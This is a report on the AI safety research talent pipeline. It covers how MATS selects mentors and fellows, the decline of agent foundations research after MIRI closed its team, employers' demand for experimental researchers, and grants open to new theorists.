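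It is less clear whether the total shrank. Full-time places with an experienced mentor at MATS fell from about 14 to perhaps two in two years, but SPAR's part-time stream could have replaced more than half of the lost hours while it lasted. High costs probably didn't cause the fall. In autumn 2026, MATS budgeted $5,000 a month for each fellow's stipend and $8,000 for computing, and people who mainly write proofs need little of the computing money. Mentors are probably scarcer than money. Demski is not on the winter 2027 mentor list, so a newcomer who wants to work on trust between agents has nobody at MATS to apply to.

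## What kinds of researcher do employers and funders ask for?

AI safety employers mostly ask for people who can run experiments. MATS interviewed 31 people across the field in early 2024 and found that few organizations wanted another researcher with a new agenda. That summer, the main employer in agent foundations closed its team. By late 2025, most technical organizations expected researchers who start agendas to become more valuable within two years. But in 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI still wanted a research lead who could write code, and the clearest openings for mathematicians were in the theory of neural networks.

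### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS held the 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, and each lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. The interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts. MATS promised them anonymity and published what it saw as their consensus, so outsiders can't check how many people held each view.

MATS sorted researchers into three types to describe what the interviewees wanted. An Iterator runs experiments quickly and uses each result to decide what to try next. MATS gave Ethan Perez as the main example and also named Neel Nanda. An Amplifier knows enough to do research but is most useful managing people and projects or communicating results. A Connector links theory to experiment and often starts a new agenda.

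MATS noted that most Connectors can design and run experiments themselves, and gave Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner as examples. Unlike Iterators, Connectors choose experiments based on a theory they have worked out, as Turner did with shard theory. A pure theorist such as Vanessa Kosoy doesn't fit any of the types well.

MATS limited the interviews to a kind of technical AI safety that favors theory with a strong basis in experiments, and did not mean them to measure demand for people like Kosoy. MATS also said it saw few opportunities for theorists whose work does not build on current AI methods. Low demand for Connectors is therefore only indirect evidence of demand for agent foundations researchers, which was presumably even lower.

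### What employers wanted in 2024

Safety teams at the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments, and most of them wanted experienced Iterators with a strong background in machine learning. Nearly every job also required excellent programming skills, because a weaker developer could easily get lost in a company's enormous codebase.

Nonprofits with fewer than ten staff wanted Iterators too. Most of them existed to pursue one Connector's vision and had little use for a second Connector. Organizations began to need Amplifiers as managers at around 20 staff. Universities also wanted Iterators most, but they rated Connectors more highly than the companies and small nonprofits did, because academics value research that relates today's language models to older ideas about AI.

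According to one of the study's main contributors, many interviewees asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors. Connectors would make up 2 or 3% of those hires.

Researchers without a job offer can apply for grants to work independently, but the funders MATS interviewed thought they already had plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals in a few established directions, such as the agendas of MATS mentors, and fewer in speculative new ones. MATS inferred that these funders would also prefer independent researchers to work as Iterators.

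Many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programs. One interviewee complained that there were a lot of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. Most organizations would still have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of important ideas. Employers were therefore mainly turning away inexperienced Connectors, a group that includes nearly every newcomer with a theory. MATS decided to favor Iterators in its own admissions, although most of its agent foundations mentors had left before it held the interviews.

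### How many chief executives does a company want?

A reader of the study objected that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. If ten organizations, each built around its founder's ideas, were each looking for five Iterators, interviews would find 50 vacancies for Iterators and none for Connectors. If the field needed ten more organizations the following year, it would also need ten more founders, but nobody could report those vacancies yet.

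MATS had deliberately said little about who should found new organizations, so the study doesn't answer this objection. The objection matters most in agent foundations, which had very few employers to interview.

Another reader pointed out that each extra person in a crowded area finds less to do. If 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably taken the easiest problems. The contributor replied that each of the interviewees' agendas could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if there were enough managers and money, but thought that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more together than 30 Iterators. One person in seven on that team is a Connector. The interviewees asked for a much smaller share because their organizations already had their Connectors.

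The number of vacancies is also a poor measure of the value of filling one. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire, even though MATS had ranked Iterators first among the large companies' needs. The contributor agreed that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. One good Connector could likewise create work for many people.

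### By late 2025, organizations expected to need more Connectors

MATS Research held another 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025, with hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government. John Teichman conducted all of them and wrote the report, which presents his impressions and gives no counts.

Iterators were still in the greatest demand, but most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the day-to-day experimental work. Organizations also expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years. Some company teams had already completely changed how they worked, and their senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones did. Beginners often accept badly designed AI-written programs that an experienced engineer would catch,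 and someone has to rewrite them later.

This is encouraging for people who want to set research agendas, but it was a forecast, and few organizations had yet acted on it. MATS had also changed its description of a Connector from someone who linked theory to experiment in 2024 to someone who creates an entirely new research paradigm in 2025. Some of the apparent rise in interest could come from the new wording.

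When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked. His impression was that companies increasingly wanted a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least an Iterator with excellent research taste (a sense of which problems are worth working on). A theorist who doesn't run experiments would not fit either description.

A shortage of supervisors made it harder for any newcomer to get hired. Senior researchers could guide only a few juniors each, so organizations looked for people who could soon work alone. As evidence of this, they valued an endorsement from a trusted colleague above publications or an interview. Fellows from agent foundations streams are probably at a disadvantage, since few senior people know their subject and most of those work outside the organizations that are hiring. Interviewees also thought three-month projects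 were often too short to show whether someone could work independently. This problem is probably worse for theorists, whose results take longer.

### MIRI closes its agent foundations team

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was the main employer in agent foundations until the end of June 2024, when it parted ways with its whole agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic as AI advanced that this kind of research would produce significant results in time. MIRI turned instead to persuading governments and the public to halt the development of more powerful AI.

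MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella as an independent group with its own money, but decided a complete separation made more sense. One reader asked why an organization that wanted a halt would not sponsor the research that a halt would leave time for. A MIRI staff member replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he was glad the work existed. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the closure, but after talking to its members decided the team would be better off raising its own money and choosing its own agenda.

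MIRI praised the team's work when it closed the team, and one employee later called it a "slam dunk" for its time. Lack of money probably wasn't the reason either, since MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, close to its spending in earlier years. MIRI therefore closed the team mainly because of how soon it expects powerful AI to arrive. People who expect it later, or who think AI could speed up the mathematics, have less reason to agree with the closure.

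Demski had worked there full-time since 2017. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) reported that the discussions leading to the closure, followed by job hunting and grant applications, had taken much of his research time in the first half of 2024. By August, he had been out of work for more than a month. People inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue the same research, and he mostly did.

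Paying for it was harder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave him a preliminary $10,000 and then rejected his full application. The Long-Term Future Fund had still not answered him when he drafted another request late that year. Small donors were contributing about $2,000 a month.

In that request, Demski asked for $144,000 to cover a year's pay and health insurance. The pay came to $60 an hour, and he thought he could earn at least $100 elsewhere. He then found a private donor willing to give $100,000, but working out how to transfer the money took about six months and some legal advice. He also applied to mentor at MATS in 2025 and did not get a place. Apart from his own students, he knew of nobody who was still working on trust between agents.

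Demski's position has since improved. In *Understanding Trust project update*, a January 2026 note, he reported that he had funding for 2025 and 2026 and was looking for more for 2027. He had taught four people through AI Safety Camp, two of whom had become his co-authors.

Other theorists raised larger sums. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes $593,000 for Sam Eisenstat, another former member of the MIRI team, with half going through MIRI. It also recommends $258,000 for John Wentworth, $202,000 for James Payor, $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which works on Kosoy's agenda, and a combined $244,000 for two AFFINE projects. These grants total $1.44 million, about 4% of the round. Experienced theorists could therefore still find support after MIRI's closure. But a grant for one person's research doesn't create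 a job newcomers can apply for, unless the recipient uses some of it to hire.

A mathematician might once have gone to MIRI to work on decision theory. MIRI still trains newcomers, but now in verification and law. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) describes an eight-week fellowship in 2026 with MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which studies how countries could agree to halt AI development and check that everyone complies. Fellows receive $1,200 a week and work mostly from home. They might look for signals that reveal whether a monitored chip is secretly training an AI model, or study how past arms treaties built confidence between hostile countries. One of the fellowship's main goals is to find full-time staff for the team.

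### What jobs require

At the leading AI companies, some safety staff do research and others build the results into products. The builders have to make a model safer without making it worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS Research, this takes senior engineering skills that people usually acquire over years in industry, and companies tend to fill these posts from their existing staff. Fellows have a better chance at the research posts, especially if they know a subject such as evaluations well. They still need to find their way around a large codebase quickly and work on it with others, which Demski's stream does not teach.

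Organizations working on AI policy complained instead that many technically strong candidates did not know which government agencies exist or how officials make policy. Interviewees thought that people learn this mainly by working in government. The organizations also wanted people who could explain technical matters in memos and meetings and get along with those who disagreed. Even very clear proofs may do little to show that a theorist is qualified for such a post.

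FAR.AI, a research nonprofit with more than 30 staff, has advertised for both Iterators and something close to a Connector. It wants a *Research Scientist* to define research directions, run experiments and write up the results. A *Research Lead* (2026) can set an agenda and build a team around it, but must also be able to write code and run experiments. FAR.AI will judge the work mainly by whether AI companies and governments change what they do, a standard that a theorem about trust would be unlikely to meet within a few years.

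Even an employer whose work is based on a mathematical theory may mainly want experimenters. The first duty listed in *Research Scientist*, a call from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, is to run experiments on models with a few hundred to tens of billions of parameters. The call closed in January 2026. In April, Timaeus said that applicants did not need to know the theory in depth. It is presumably easier to teach a good experimenter some of the mathematics than to find someone who already has both skills.

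The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the clearest exception. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists visiting positions at ARC that are open all year and typically last ten weeks. The ideal candidate has a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science. Most of ARC's researchers started as visitors. Full-time posts pay between $150,000 and $400,000 a year.

In an earlier call, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expected to offer permanent jobs to about half of its visitors. It planned to hire people without a trial visit only if they already had a research record that others could readily judge. The visit is valuable to a new theorist because it doesn't depend on an endorsement from someone well known. But ARC paused hiring in January 2024 for at least several months, and a fellow from Demski's stream would have to switch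 to the mathematics of neural networks to work there.

The largest new employer of theorists may be Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute founded in 2026. It hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to combine mathematical theory with experiments and heavy use of AI. The founders think AI companies have put too much of their safety research into purely empirical projects. Their interests include agent foundations, and one job they advertised, with a September 2026 deadline, was for a philosopher whose research could lead to experiments.

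Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentorship. Its founders acknowledge that it could make things worse for newcomers by recruiting experienced researchers who might otherwise have taught them, and they have asked for ideas about creating jobs for younger researchers elsewhere. So the strongest demand for theorists is for people who have already finished their training, and recent graduates of a three-month program will rarely qualify.

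### Grants for a new theorist

A fellow who leaves a theory stream without a job can apply for a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund held another round in 2026, and EA Funds, a grantmaker that grew out of the effective altruism movement, opened a new fund for AI. Other options include the Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. FAR.AI also makes grants, which it describes in *Grantmaking*.

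| Funder | Money available | Could a new theorist apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EA Funds | About $1 million to start; grants typically below $150,000 | Yes, at any time |
| Foresight Institute | $4.5–5.5 million a year; grants from $10,000 to over $300,000 | Individuals can apply by set deadlines |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $10–20 million in the main track | No, applications closed in April |
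| Cooperative AI Foundation | $10 million | No, applications closed in August |
| FAR.AI | $12 million from Open Philanthropy | Only if an established expert nominates them |

EA Funds is probably the best place for a beginner to start looking for funding. Its Transformative AI Fund replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $42,000. A grant of that size would give a recent fellow several months to finish a proof. The new fund's managers expect most grants to achieve little and hope that a few will achieve a lot. They also want to hear about ideas that nobody has asked for. These preferences suit speculative theory much better than those of the funders MATS interviewed in 2024.

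But the managers are mainly trying to get new organizations started, because they expect the field to receive much more money than existing groups can spend. Their first $1 million would cover only six grants of $150,000, and a theorist working alone would have to compete with founders for them.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's fund is closer to agent foundations in subject. It covers how groups of AI agents might collude, come into conflict or start to behave like a single agent. It builds on earlier work that includes papers by Jesse Clifton, Andrew Critch and Caspar Oesterheld, all of whom have been on MATS mentor lists. A newcomer with a theory of how agents cooperate might have had a good case for funding, but would need to wait for another call.

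Practical obstacles can also favor established researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for Wentworth's and Payor's research through charities, so a newcomer would probably also need to find a charity to receive the money. University researchers don't have this problem. In February 2026, Amii, a Canadian AI institute, announced that two of its fellows, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, had won grants from a coalition led by the UK AI Security Institute. Both already held research chairs. A new theorist might be more likely to benefit from such a grant by joining a professor's group than by applying alone.

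People who need more training before seeking a job have had at least one new option, a residential seminar that AFFINE held near Prague from late April to late May 2026. Demski was one of the mentors. AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* offered free accommodation and meals. The organizers believe that funding incentives push newcomers toward problems that give quick results, and they wanted to give people time for slower work. They have since asked for money to plan another seminar and a fellowship, according to Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*.

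## Were newcomers steered away from agent foundations, or did they choose other work?

MATS steered newcomers toward experiments to some extent, as Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, said in 2023. But its decisions probably don't explain the whole decline of agent foundations. In winter 2024–25, the only cohort with figures for every stage of mentor selection, researchers in the agency category made up just 17% of mentor applicants, and selection reduced the category to 13% of fellows. Applicants' preferences don't fully explain the decline either. In summer 2026, people interested in theory were more likely than others to impress a mentor and still be waitlisted.

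Channeling here means a change in what newcomers work on that results from a program's decisions rather than from what its applicants and mentors want. One test is whether the same people would have produced a different mix of research if the program had made different decisions. A decision made to please a funder counts, because applicants and mentors did not ask for it. A mentor's move to other work after losing interest in theory does not count. It would also be channeling if a theorist wanted to mentor but never applied because they expected to be rejected. This case is the hardest because it would not appear in the figures.

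### The chain of trust

MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust". Staff choose advisors, advisors rate the people who want to mentor, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their own projects. Staff can step in at every stage, but they mostly defer to the advisors and mentors because they can't judge every branch of AI safety. The drawback is that if the advisors think little of a subject, it gets few mentors and therefore few fellows.

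For winter 2024–25, staff listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30, and ended up with the 12 who were available. Most worked in more than one field. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability, five on alignment evaluations or demonstrations, and five on governance or security. Three worked on cooperative AI, value alignment or agent foundations, but only one of them on agent foundations.

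MATS later named ten of the 12 advisors. Five of the ten have also been MATS mentors: Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Lee Sharkey, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda. All five mainly supervise empirical work. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves, but established mentors still had a large say in who joined them as mentors.

Advisors rated applicants from 1 to 10 and suggested how many fellows each applicant should have. All but one applicant had at least three ratings, and the median was four. Since only one advisor worked on agent foundations, most of the ratings for an applicant in that field would have come from advisors in other fields.

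MATS generally accepted anyone with an average rating of 7 or more. It also accepted some people rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it thought its sample of advisors might be biased. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' ratings.

Suppose the specialist gives a theorist a 9 and three other advisors each give her a 6. The average is 6.75, so staff could still accept her for variety. If the other three each give her a 3, the average drops to 4.5, and she is rejected unless staff weight the specialist's score much more heavily. The safeguard works well for a subject that most advisors find mediocre, but less well for one they consider a waste of time.

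One reader complained that a breakdown of advisors by field was not enough for outsiders to check the process. Knowing the advisors' names helps, but the ratings are still private. For summer 2025, MATS kept the ten named advisors and added five more, including Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of ILIAD's organizers. A program trying to get rid of agent foundations would be unlikely to have asked him. But nobody on the early mentor list for the following winter clearly worked on agent foundations.

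### Winter 2024–25, stage by stage

MATS published the number of mentor applicants, accepted mentors and fellows in each area for this cohort. The rates are calculated from those numbers.

| Area | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
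| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| All areas | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

MATS gives the total number of applicants as 87, one more than its figures by area add up to.

Agency applicants had a slightly lower acceptance rate than average, but one more acceptance would have raised it from 40% to 47%, above the overall rate. The gap is too small to show a bias against them. Interpretability, which is mostly empirical, had the lowest acceptance rate, at 29%. MATS had already said it wanted to reduce its large share of interpretability research, so the low rate shows how much the program could change its mix of research when it wanted to.

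Agency mentors also received fewer fellows each. If the category had kept its 17% share through both stages, it would have had about 13 fellows instead of 10. Roughly one of those three places was lost when MATS chose the mentors, and the other two when it allocated fellows among them. Mentors' preferences may partly explain the loss of those two, since some took fewer fellows than MATS offered.

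The differences between areas are larger when both stages are combined. Four fellows ended up working in oversight and control for every three people who applied to mentor in that area, compared with two for every three in agency.

But most of the fall in the agency category's share happened before this round of selection. The category had 59% of mentors in winter 2022–23. Two years later, it would have had only 17% even if MATS had accepted everyone who applied.

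Selection did greatly affect the absolute number of agency mentors, though. Fifteen agency researchers applied to be mentors, compared with the ten announced as mentors two years earlier, and MATS turned down nine of the fifteen. It had room for only 80 fellows, while applicants had asked for 223 in total, so it had to disappoint many applicants in every area. But it could have had more agency mentors than ever before if it had prioritized them over applicants in other areas.

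The figures give little information about agent foundations alone. Of the six accepted agency mentors, only Michael Cohen might count as working on it, and the other five worked in neighboring fields. If Cohen counts, anywhere from 1 to 10 of the 15 applicants could have been in agent foundations, so its acceptance rate could have been anything from 10% to 100%.

### Who made the decisions in 2022 and 2023?

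MATS lost most of its agent foundations mentors in 2023, before it had a formal advisory board. In its report on winter 2023–24, MATS said it still planned to introduce one. At that time, prospective mentors filled in a form, and MATS's executives decided whom to accept. They considered what trusted experts thought of the person, how much the research might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and whether it could lead to a new paradigm if the field needed one.

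MATS considered how each mentor would affect the field as a whole, and acknowledged that a program of its size "might unintentionally steer" the field. It was therefore aware of the risk, although this doesn't show how often that awareness changed a decision.

Kidd told Haimes, who hosts the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he had chosen the summer 2022 mentors himself, mostly people whose writing had influenced him or who spent time in the same offices. He later thought this was a very arbitrary way to determine the future of AI safety. When MATS received funding for 60 participants, he started asking leading researchers whom the program should work with.

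The first cohort of about that size, winter 2022–23, had four agent foundations mentors, the most of any cohort, so expert advice does not always work against the subject. A few people's judgment also produced that cohort's 24% share, which was not the share newcomers would have chosen for themselves. A fall from 24% shows that the program changed.

Six of the ten agency mentors did not return for summer 2023. Kidd said that MATS had turned down only about two of the people who offered to mentor, so rejections can explain at most about two of these departures. The others may have been busy or no longer interested. Nate Soares, for example, grew pessimistic about agent foundations. Vanessa Kosoy came back the following winter, so MATS had not permanently excluded her.

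But a program can steer people without rejecting many of them. In the same discussion, Kidd described MATS as mainly a program for "prosaic" alignment, which assumes that advanced AI will be built much like today's systems. He thought most of its research should be prosaic, because projects that frequently "touch reality" often do the most to reduce risk. MATS supported more speculative research mainly for the discoveries it might produce, and as a hedge in case the main approach failed.

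This is the clearest evidence that newcomers were steered, and it shows that the steering was partly deliberate. Kidd and his colleagues built the program around the research they thought was most useful. A theorist who knew this might not have offered. However, Kidd pointed out that the summer 2023 MATS program included projects in agent foundations, cooperative AI and other neglected areas.

### Did funders want less theory?

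Funders had some influence. Kidd said in 2023 that their preferences partly determined which mentors MATS supported. He largely agreed with them but was looking for other donors so that MATS could support more speculative research. With different funders, MATS would probably have supported somewhat more of this research, though not necessarily in agent foundations.

The choice of mentors also affected the size of a cohort. MATS could support more fellows if it raised more money, and the amount it raised depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about that round's mentors. This gave MATS an incentive to choose mentors whom funders admired, at least in winter 2023–24, when it could not afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted.

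Kidd also modeled the advisory panel on how MATS's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), decided what to support. He studied its process, then recruited the kind of experts it would consult. The funder liked the system and gave MATS more money over time.

Haimes suggested that MATS was choosing mentors to attract funding, but Kidd disagreed. In the early days, grant managers at the funder, Coefficient Giving, had discussed with MATS the kinds of research they wanted to support, but MATS had not consulted them about its choice of mentors for at least two and a half years. Direct pressure from the funder is therefore unlikely to explain the choice of mentors for the most recent cohorts. But if MATS and the funder trust the same experts, those experts will already have given low ratings to the research the funder would not have paid for, so the funder doesn't need to object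 to anyone.

According to Kidd, other donors have been more selective about what MATS does with their money, partly because they want to fill gaps that Coefficient Giving has left. This could help agent foundations if those donors see it as a gap. In 2024, however, MATS thought that funders in general set a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms, which fits the interviews in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*.

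### Were there enough theorists to mentor?

MATS can only choose from people who are able and willing to mentor. In late 2025, it found that the whole AI safety field was short of supervisors, and agent foundations was a small subject even before MIRI closed its team working on it.

MATS has had plenty of prospective mentors since 2024. Mentor applicants rose from 87 for winter 2024–25 to 115 for summer 2025 and 275 for summer 2026. Kidd said that MATS had to reject about 80% of the summer 2026 applicants. That would leave about 55, but MATS counted 100 mentors that summer, possibly because several people could share one application. There is no breakdown by field for the two later rounds, so it's unclear how many of the additional applicants were theorists.

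MATS turned Abram Demski down as a mentor in 2025, then accepted him for summer 2026. A shortage of experienced theorists therefore can't fully explain why MATS has so few agent foundations mentors. This is only one case, but no cohort since 2023 has had more than two known mentors in the field, so a single rejection can halve the number or reduce it to zero.

For summer 2026, about 30 advisors reviewed the mentor applications. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% and rejected the bottom 40% without further discussion. For the applicants in between, staff looked at the past ratings of returning mentors, and considered new mentors' merits and whether they would make the program more varied. Staff also listed research agendas they thought deserved a boost, and Kidd liked the idea of perhaps 20 "moonshot" bets.

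Demski and Richard Ngo both had streams that summer. The policy may have helped them, though Kidd did not say which agendas received a boost. It could also work against theorists. Someone whom most advisors rated poorly would be rejected before staff considered variety. Most theorists would also have had no recent ratings from fellows to support their applications, because few agent foundations mentors had stayed at MATS.

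Kidd estimates that MATS had no room for at least 100 good mentors whose names he passed on to other programs, and he contacted as many suitable programs as he could find. Some newcomers may therefore have studied theory elsewhere.

### Coding tests and the weight of mathematics

A training program that selects fellows for coding ability will admit more people who do experiments. For winter 2023–24, MATS paid an outside company, CodeSignal, to test applicants' general programming ability. It could afford to test only 20 to 32% of each mentor's applicants. Of the people it accepted, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants.

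But the coding tests were only for empirical streams, and MATS had already lost all but one of its agent foundations mentors, so the tests can't have caused that loss. The Theory track still has no coding test.

The tests could still influence what people learn before they apply. MATS advises applicants to improve their machine learning and software engineering skills, attend technical bootcamps, and practice coding problems if their streams require a test. It doesn't give similar advice about learning to write proofs, although it suggests PIBBSS as a way to gain research experience. Someone who hasn't decided between theory and experiments might reasonably start with programming.

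MATS (2026) examined how fellows were selected in 31 short analyses dated May 10, 2026. They are unsigned, but they use application records and mentors' evaluations that outsiders can't obtain, so they almost certainly come from MATS or someone working for it. Some of the notes suggest that an AI agent did much of the work.

According to MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, applicants to the Empirical track for summer 2026 received a score made up as follows:

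score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Mathematics therefore counted for 7% of the total (0.35 × 0.20). If each part were marked out of ten, raising an applicant's mathematics mark from zero to ten would add only 0.7 points to the overall mark.

MATS also multiplied an applicant's mark for research skills by 0.6 if their research was far from the streams' work. A mathematician with an 8 for research would then get 2.4 points for it instead of 4. That loss of 1.6 points is more than twice what a perfect mark for mathematics could add.

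The formula applied only to empirical applicants. It made the Empirical track harder for mathematicians without a background in AI to enter, so it is unlikely to have pushed theorists into experiments and, if anything, kept them out.

Mentors seem to have given mathematics more weight than the formula did. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* looked at 480 empirical applicants, of whom 65 had been ranked by at least one stream, and calculated which weights would best predict who was ranked. The resulting weights were 23% for mathematics and zero for machine learning engineering. They were only slightly better than the formula's weights at distinguishing ranked applicants from the rest, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

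The analyses also contradict themselves about how much control and oversight streams valued mathematics. The text of *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* says they gave it a strongly negative weight, but the table on the same page shows a small positive one, +0.15. MATS's summary, *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentions no penalty for mathematics, only that these streams valued software and soft skills, so the table is probably right. Interpretability streams had by far the strongest preference for mathematics, at +1.16.

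The coding test may not even have been good at finding successful experimenters. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared three cohorts from winter 2024–25 to winter 2026. In a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score 70 to 78% of the time. But fellows with higher scores did not get better evaluations from their mentors (correlations ranged from −0.18 to +0.02). This could be partly because the admitted fellows already had similar scores, but MATS still had little evidence that the test was choosing the right people.

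### What did applicants want?

The best evidence that newcomers preferred other work is from 2024. MATS collected the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors for that year's two selection rounds, and interpretability was the most popular area in both groups. MATS reported that both the summer applicants and the potential mentors were most interested in understanding existing models, less interested in controlling AI or getting it to solve the safety problem, and least interested in theory such as agent foundations and cooperative AI.

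These preferences can't explain what happened in 2023. MATS chooses mentors before it chooses applicants, so the applicants in one round can influence the mentor list only in later rounds. By 2024, most of the agent foundations mentors were gone, so people who wanted to work with them had less reason to apply.

One person with no programming background said they were looking for a mentor who would leave room for thinking about intelligence. Most mentors seemed to want help testing specific hypotheses, which made the person unsure about applying at all. A critic of MATS made a similar point about the people who do get in, arguing that their interests partly reflect the program's own decisions because it chooses both mentors and fellows.

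People may also choose experiments because they need a job. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, more than 60% of fellows thought that their publication record was an obstacle to a career in AI safety. Ngo has observed that projects with easily judged results do more for fellows' careers, even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking. For one cohort, he chose people who would be happy to think for the whole program without feeling much pressure to produce something. If fellows avoid theory to improve their job prospects, employers have influenced their choice more than MATS has.

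Mentors' interview questions can have a similar effect. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant for summer 2024 recalled that mentors were most interested in earlier work on a benchmark and on evaluations, and asked much less about conceptual work, such as a survey paper on deception by AI systems. Theory mentors might have asked different questions, but there were few of them to apply to.

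By summer 2026, many MATS applicants were interested in theory. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 687 of the 2,203 applicants (31%) included Theory among the tracks they selected. The table compares them with the other applicants.

| Stage | Selected Theory | Did not select Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,516 |
| Applied to particular streams | 229 (33%) | 575 (38%) |
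| Ranked by at least one stream | 75 (11%) | 114 (8%) |
| Received an offer | 36 (5%) | 90 (6%) |

The second row is less certain than the others, because MATS elsewhere gives the total for that stage as 1,059 instead of 804.

Mentors were more likely to rank applicants who had selected Theory than those who had not, but only 48% of the ranked Theory applicants received an offer, compared with 79% of the other ranked applicants. The 39 ranked Theory applicants who received no offer went on the waiting list, where they made up 62% of the 63 names. If suitable Theory candidates had been scarce, mentors would have ranked few of them, and nearly all of those ranked would have received offers.

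The figures don't show how many of the 39 wanted agent foundations. Many had probably selected Empirical as well, and some of the 36 offers may have been for empirical streams. The Theory track also included the mathematics of neural networks.

MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams that each ranked at least five people. The median stream ranked seven. Demski and Ngo each ranked 13, and only one stream ranked more. The two lists may overlap, and mentors differ in how many people they rank. But at the program's average of 1.2 fellows per mentor, Demski and Ngo would each have had room for only one or two.

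## Should training programs follow the demand for empirical researchers?

Programs have good reasons to follow demand when allocating most of their places, but job openings are a poor guide to how much theory the field needs. A large research area creates more jobs than a small one even if it is no more promising, so a program that follows the job market mostly reproduces the field's current mix of research. The share of places given to theory therefore needs a separate justification. So far, the record of agent foundations supports reserving some places for it as a hedge, but not a large share.

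### The case for following demand

Ryan Kidd prefers research that "touches reality", with speculative work as a hedge, and this view is part of the case for following demand. The full case depends on four assumptions: experiments correct mistakes quickly, safety teams have more experiments than people to run them, short programs can train experimenters, and powerful AI may arrive before theory produces useful results.

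In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Neel Nanda said that researchers find out within minutes or hours whether their code works, within days or weeks whether they designed a good experiment, and within months whether the project was a good idea. He therefore advises newcomers to start with the skills that have the fastest feedback and not worry about research taste. A theorist can check a proof fairly quickly but may wait years to learn whether its assumptions describe any real system. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, argues that because nearly all progress in deep learning came from experiments and intuition, often through crude tricks, progress in making these systems safe will probably come the same way.

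But experiments only correct mistakes about the systems that researchers test, and only if the researchers are careful. In *leogao's Shortform*, leogao estimates that a surprising result in one's own experiment has an 80% chance of being a bug. Even a sound result on today's models may not hold for a much more capable model that is trying to deceive its overseers. Nanda says companies usually fix a safety issue by adding training examples, which often works, but he acknowledges that he doesn't expect this to work for deception.

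The evidence that jobs are going unfilled is mixed. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, the company's safety team says a shortage of people is by far its biggest bottleneck. But *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that most fellows aimed to join a leading AI company, with no clear case of one who succeeded. By December 2024, 33% of the group were doing independent research, 17% had no job, and 6% worked at technical safety organizations. These percentages would fit a group of about 18, so the 6% may be one person.

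The field is short of senior people to mentor beginners, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also concludes, so a team can have many experiments to run and still have few openings for beginners. A program that followed demand would train more research managers and future mentors before it added more junior experimenters.

Short programs seem to suit experimenters. Nanda takes about eight MATS fellows roughly every six months, puts them in pairs, and meets each pair for 90 minutes a week, or six hours a week in total. The fellows write the code and learn from running it. Nanda mostly contributes judgment about what to try next, which takes him little time but would be hard for them to replace. But he looks for people who can already work fairly independently. MATS also said in 2024 that choosing applicants who were 90% of the way there was more reliable than training even a very fast learner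 from scratch. If much of a program's value comes from finding people who are nearly ready, it could look for nearly ready theorists too.

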